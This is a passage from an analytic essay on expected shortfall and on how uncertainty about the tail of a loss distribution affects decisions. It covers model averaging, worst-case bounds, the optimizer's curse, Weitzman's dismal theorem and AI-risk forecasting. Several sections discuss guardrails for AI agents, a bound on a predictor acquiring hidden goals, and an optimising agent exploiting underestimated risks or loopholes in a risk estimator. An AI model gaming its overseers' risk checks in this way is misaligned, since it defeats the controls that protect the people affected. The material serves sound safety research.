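| Learn quantiles of a harm score for each prompt and level | Liu and colleagues did this as part of training, up to level 0.9 |
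| Reduce or limit the ES of a harm score | Liu and colleagues, Chittepu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did this |
| Convert AI capabilities into a loss to society | Anterola and colleagues did this for mean cyber losses, with assumed inputs |
| Compute the ES of a process that includes AI | Perrier did this for an imaginary business |
| Use learned quantiles as inputs to a model of societal loss | Not done |
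| Check the resulting ES against actual losses | Not done |

The sixth step would be technically easy because Perrier's copula simulation already draws a random quantile level for each stage and computes the outcome at that level. A trained network could supply these outcomes in place of the assumed distribution. The obstacle is training data, since the network would need many records of losses from AI failures, including very large losses. A language model could estimate the quantiles without such records, but language models' intervals for future quantities have so far been too narrow.

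## How should decisions allow for doubt about the tail?

Even if we knew the loss distribution exactly, we couldn't say what the next loss would be, because that depends on chance. Doubt about which distribution is right is a separate problem, and more records and better theories can reduce this doubt but not chance. In the tail, where records are scarce, doubt can contribute far more to expected shortfall than chance does.

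### Averaging the models or their ES values

Suppose engineers have two models of a new chemical plant and find them equally credible. Under one model the plant can't explode, and under the other it has a 2% chance of exploding and causing a loss of 100.

| Model | Chance of losing 100 | ES at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| The plant can't explode | 0% | 0 |
| The plant may explode | 2% | 100 |
| Averaged distribution | 1% | 100 |

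The average of the two models' ES values is 50, but the ES of the averaged distribution is 100. For a decision about one plant, 100 is the better figure, because explosions make up the entire worst 1% of outcomes in the averaged distribution. Averaging the ES values accounts for the worst outcomes within each model but gives no extra weight to the possibility that the more pessimistic model is right.

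The ES of the averaged distribution is at least the average of the models' ES values. For any threshold c, Rockafellar and Uryasev's m(c) for the averaged distribution is the average of the models' own m(c) values, each of which is at least that model's ES. The ES of the averaged distribution can also exceed every model's ES. In the earlier coin toss, both losses had an ES of 10 at level 0.9, and their mixture had an ES of 12.5.

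Doubt about a design also applies at once to every plant that shares it, much as a weakness in an AI model affects every copy. For a hundred plants, the ES of the total loss at 0.99 is about 600 with the two models, but would be about 440 if each plant had an independent 1% chance of exploding.

### How little doubt is needed

Suppose an analyst applies the standard example, with an ES of 20 at level 0.99, to the first use of a new technology, but also gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a model that predicts a loss of 1,000,000. That loss adds 0.0001 × 1,000,000/0.01 = 10,000 to ES.

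| Probability of the alarming model | ES at 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 120 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,020 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,020 |

Few people should be 99.99% sure that a tail model fits a situation nobody has tried. ES changes almost in proportion to the probability they assign to the model not fitting, but nobody can reliably tell a probability of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000,000.

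Bayes' rule gives more weight to models that predicted the records well, which helps only if the models disagree about something the records show. For the accidents in the earlier example, suppose we give equal weight to a model in which 1 in 100,000 becomes self-spreading and a model in which none do. A record of 10,000 accidents with no self-spreading case has a probability of about 90% under the first model and 100% under the second, so the first model's weight falls only from 50% to 47.5%. Averaging over models is still the most natural way to include doubt in ES, but the weights often come from judgement instead of data.

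### The worst ES in a set of distributions

An analyst who can't defend any weights may instead list the distributions that seem possible and use the highest ES among them. ES is already the mean under the worst permitted reweighting of probabilities, and this method also takes the worst distribution on the list. It avoids weights, but the result depends on which distributions are listed. For the new technology, the result is 1,000,000 if the list includes the alarming model and 20 if it doesn't.

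One standard list contains every distribution with a given mean μ and standard deviation σ. The highest ES is then

μ + σ√(α/(1−α)).

To see why, let Z be the factor by which the opponent multiplies each outcome's probability. Z averages 1 and never exceeds 1/(1−α), so its variance is at most 1/(1−α) − 1, or α/(1−α). The gap between ES and the mean is the covariance of Z with the loss, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations.

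*Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) describes a distribution that attains the same bound for the quantile. It puts probability 1−α on a loss of μ + σ√(α/(1−α)) and the rest on a single smaller loss. Its worst 1−α of outcomes are all equal, so it attains the bound for ES too. The bound is much higher than ES for familiar light-tailed losses:

| Level | Worst case | Exponential loss | Normal loss |
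|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.0σ above the mean | 2.3σ | 1.8σ |
| 0.99 | 9.9σ | 4.6σ | 2.7σ |
| 0.999 | 31.6σ | 6.9σ | 3.4σ |

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) credits Zymler and colleagues with discovering that the worst-case quantile and the worst-case ES are equal when only the mean μ and standard deviation σ are known. Choosing ES over the quantile therefore gains nothing in that case. *Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures* (2016) derives similar formulas for other coherent measures, in which the worst case is μ plus a multiple of σ.

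Extra knowledge about the tail doesn't always lower the worst case. *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) studies the case where an analyst also knows that ES lies within some band. The worst case of a more general weighted average of quantiles stays the same until the band excludes the ES of the distribution that was already the worst, so a vague assurance that the tail isn't too bad may not lower it.

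The larger problem is that σ depends on the tail too. In the standard example σ is infinite, so the bound is infinite even though ES is 20. If the analyst estimates σ from a typical record of 10,000 losses, the bound is about 28. That covers the true ES of 20 but gives no protection against the loss of 1,000,000, which would have raised σ greatly if the record had contained it.

### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

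One compromise is to use the weights only to decide which theories are plausible, then act on the most pessimistic of those. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues apply this to a guardrail for AI agents in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2025). The guardrail rejects an action if its probability of harm is too high under any plausible theory.

The guardrail ranks theories by their current weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction β of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. For example:

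| Theory | Weight | Weight as a share of the total so far | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 0.2% |
| C | 9% | 9% | 4% |
| D | 1% | 1% | 50% |

With β = 5%, the guardrail keeps theories A, B and C and uses a harm probability of 4%. The weighted average over all four theories is about 1%, so if the limit is 2%, the guardrail would reject the action but averaging would allow it. With β = 0.5%, the guardrail also keeps D and uses a harm probability of 50%.

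Bengio and colleagues prove that if β is below δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1−δ the true probability of harm never exceeds the guardrail's figure for any action. In the proof, the inverse of the true theory's weight doesn't rise on average as data arrive, so by Ville's inequality that weight is unlikely ever to fall below δ times its starting value. The data needn't be independent, but the theories must form a countable set that includes the true one with a positive starting weight.

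One test of the idea used a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which too high a reward causes an explosion. There were 1,024 theories with equal starting weights, so a 95% guarantee requires β to be below about 1 in 20,000. When β was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented deaths but left the agent with little reward. When β was close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often died. The guarantee holds, but in this test the middling values of β that left the agent useful gave no clear advantage over a guardrail that averages over theories.

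*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of this work, objects to the assumption that the set of theories contains the true one. For a system that acts in the open world, checking this requires showing that its model of the world is adequate, which is much of the safety problem the bound was supposed to address. The critique adds that the bound offers no fallback if the assumption fails. Bengio and colleagues say that, with independent data, the weights would concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. That wouldn't make the bound hold, because a theory can match ordinary data closely and still miss a rare catastrophe.

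The paper bounds the probability of a harmful event, not ES. Its argument would extend to ES, because if the plausible set contains the true theory, the highest ES under any theory in the set is at least the true ES. But if even one plausible theory had ξ of 1 or more, the highest ES would be infinite, and the guardrail would reject every action to which that theory applied.

### Whether the predictor itself is dangerous

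A guardrail also fails if the network that estimates harm gives misleadingly low answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address this for their proposed Scientist AI, a system that predicts what is true without pursuing goals. They call a predictor dangerous if its use behind a guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harmful event by more than a set amount. They prove that

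probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of randomly initialised predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss. C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound, R × C, would be one in a million.

The paper doesn't measure R or C. It argues that R is small because the harms in question require many coordinated errors, which random predictors would hardly ever make, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its predictions. The bound covers hidden goals that arise in the predictor but excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The paper also leaves open whether the available data are enough to recognise the relevant hazards. Most of the doubt about a catastrophic tail comes from these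 omitted sources, and the bound applies to a probability rather than to ES.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* also criticises an earlier version of the Scientist AI proposal. The proposal's argument that the system lacks goals holds only while nobody builds an agent around the predictor. According to the critique, no theorem about training can prevent someone from doing so. The 2026 paper places the safety of such agents outside its scope.

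### When an agent picks the lowest estimate

When someone chooses the action with the lowest estimated ES, that estimate tends to be too low, even if the estimate for each action is unbiased. Suppose ten actions all have a true ES of 20, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 15.4, so the chosen action looks much safer than it is.

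Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named and analysed this effect for decisions that maximise value. It also holds for losses, because the chosen action's estimated ES is no higher than the estimate for the truly safest action, and its true ES is no lower. The chosen action's estimate minus its true ES is therefore at most the estimation error for the truly safest action, which is zero on average.

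The effect persists when the actions' true ES values differ. With true values of 17, 20 and 23 and the same errors, the chosen action's estimate is on average 1.6 too low. The figures in the 2006 article would give only 0.7, but Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction that traced those figures to a mistake in their simulation. Errors that all the estimates share reduce the effect. If every estimate were too low by the same amount, the ranking would be right, although the chosen action's estimate would still be too low.

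Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior distribution for the true values. If the true values vary around 20 with standard deviation s, and an estimate has error e, the corrected estimate is

20 + (s²/(s² + e²)) × (estimate − 20).

With s = 3 and e = 3, the correction raises an estimate of 15.4 to 17.7. It can also change the choice. With the same s, an estimate of 14 with an error of 6 becomes 18.8, while an estimate of 16 with an error of 1 becomes 16.4, so the action with the higher original estimate is now the better choice.

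Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the prior should come from. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis partly answers this by learning the spread of true values from the estimates themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) reports that Smith and Winkler used this analysis, as did a similar article a year later. Ben-Haim instead proposes setting an acceptable limit and choosing the action whose estimate could be wrong by the largest multiple of its error without breaking the limit. If the limit is 25, the margin is nine times the error for the estimate of 16 and 1.8 times the error for the estimate of 14. This method needs no prior, but someone has to choose the limit. Re-estimating the chosen action from fresh records also removes the selection effect, provided there are enough records.

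A strong optimiser makes the problem worse because it searches more actions. If every action has a true ES of 20 and the errors are the same as before, the lowest estimate averages 10.3 among a thousand actions and 5.4 among a million.

The network may also badly underestimate ES for actions unlike any in its training data. Suppose one action in 1,000 has a true ES of 10,000 but an estimate of only 5. A set of ten actions has about a 1% chance of including such an action, but a set of 10,000 almost certainly includes one. The optimiser will then usually pick it, because the lowest of the ordinary estimates averages about 8. A correction for normally distributed errors would not prevent this. An ES estimate that is good enough to describe a risk may therefore be unsafe to optimise. Bengio and colleagues list a related open problem, that an agent may learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

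### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that doubt about the tail can dominate an entire cost-benefit analysis. In his model, the growth of consumption between today and a distant future equals a known mean plus sZ, where Z may have a light tail but the scale s is unknown. People infer s from n observations and a prior that falls as a power of s.

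Averaging over the remaining doubt about s gives growth a power-law tail. If Z is normal, for example, growth follows a Student t distribution. The value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially as growth gets worse, while the probability of such growth falls only as a power. The expected value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, however many observations there are.

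To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, which depends on how much society would pay to reduce the probability of its own destruction. He proves in his dismal theorem that the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as this amount grows. With his parameter values, the minimum is 1% of present consumption if a life is valued at 100 times yearly consumption, and 0.1% if it is valued at 1,000 times.

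The theorem's infinite ES comes from combining the power-law tail with a utility function in which the last units of consumption are almost infinitely valuable. The ES of lost consumption, for example, is still finite, because nobody can lose more than all their consumption. For growth itself, 100 observations give a tail index of only about 0.01.

Nordhaus (2010) replied that Weitzman's theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. He is right about the infinite value, and Weitzman accepts that a different prior or a cut-off removes it. But Weitzman answers that the result then depends on the prior or cut-off, which nobody knows how to set. Weitzman (2011) later said he is far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular formalism. That position is more defensible, because an infinite value can't rank two policies that both leave some chance of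 ruin.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Weitzman concludes that the more speculative a tail probability is, the less a risk-averse society can ignore it. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* draws nearly the opposite conclusion about human extinction caused by AI. It argues that forecasters have neither similar past events to count nor a reliable theory to calculate from. For asteroids, they can use thousands of small impacts and the physics of collisions to estimate the risk of large ones. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters, even after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other.

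The essay also argues that a good track record can't show that someone's tail estimates are right. If a forecaster never gives a probability below 1% but is otherwise perfect, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show with a standard score that a fully accurate forecaster is better.

That figure compares total scores on different sets of questions, and directly counting how many of the forecast events happen is a much more sensitive test. If a forecaster gives 1% to events whose real chance is one in a million, about 300 such forecasts without an event would be enough to reject the 1%. Finding 300 events that resemble extinction by AI is harder, so the lack of comparable events is the essay's stronger argument.

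The essay recommends policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, and it rejects restrictions on AI development. A reader's comment objects that the risk could also be high, so policies should help in that case too. The essay's answer, in a footnote, is that those who want to restrict people's freedom bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable demand for burdensome restrictions, but it is a principle about legitimate government, not evidence that the risk is low. Leaving a model that predicts high risk out of the calculation amounts to estimating its probability as zero.

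A break-even calculation needs less precision. Suppose a measure would remove the threat of losing 1,000,000 in the new-technology example. At level 0.99, a measure that is sure to cost 50 lowers ES if the alarming model's probability is above about 1 in 2 million. One that costs 5,000 lowers ES only if that probability is above about 1 in 20,000. People whose estimates range from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 could all support the cheaper measure while disagreeing about the other. The essay's requirement that a policy help even if the risk is negligible would rule out both measures, along with any other precaution whose only benefit is to prevent the catastrophe.
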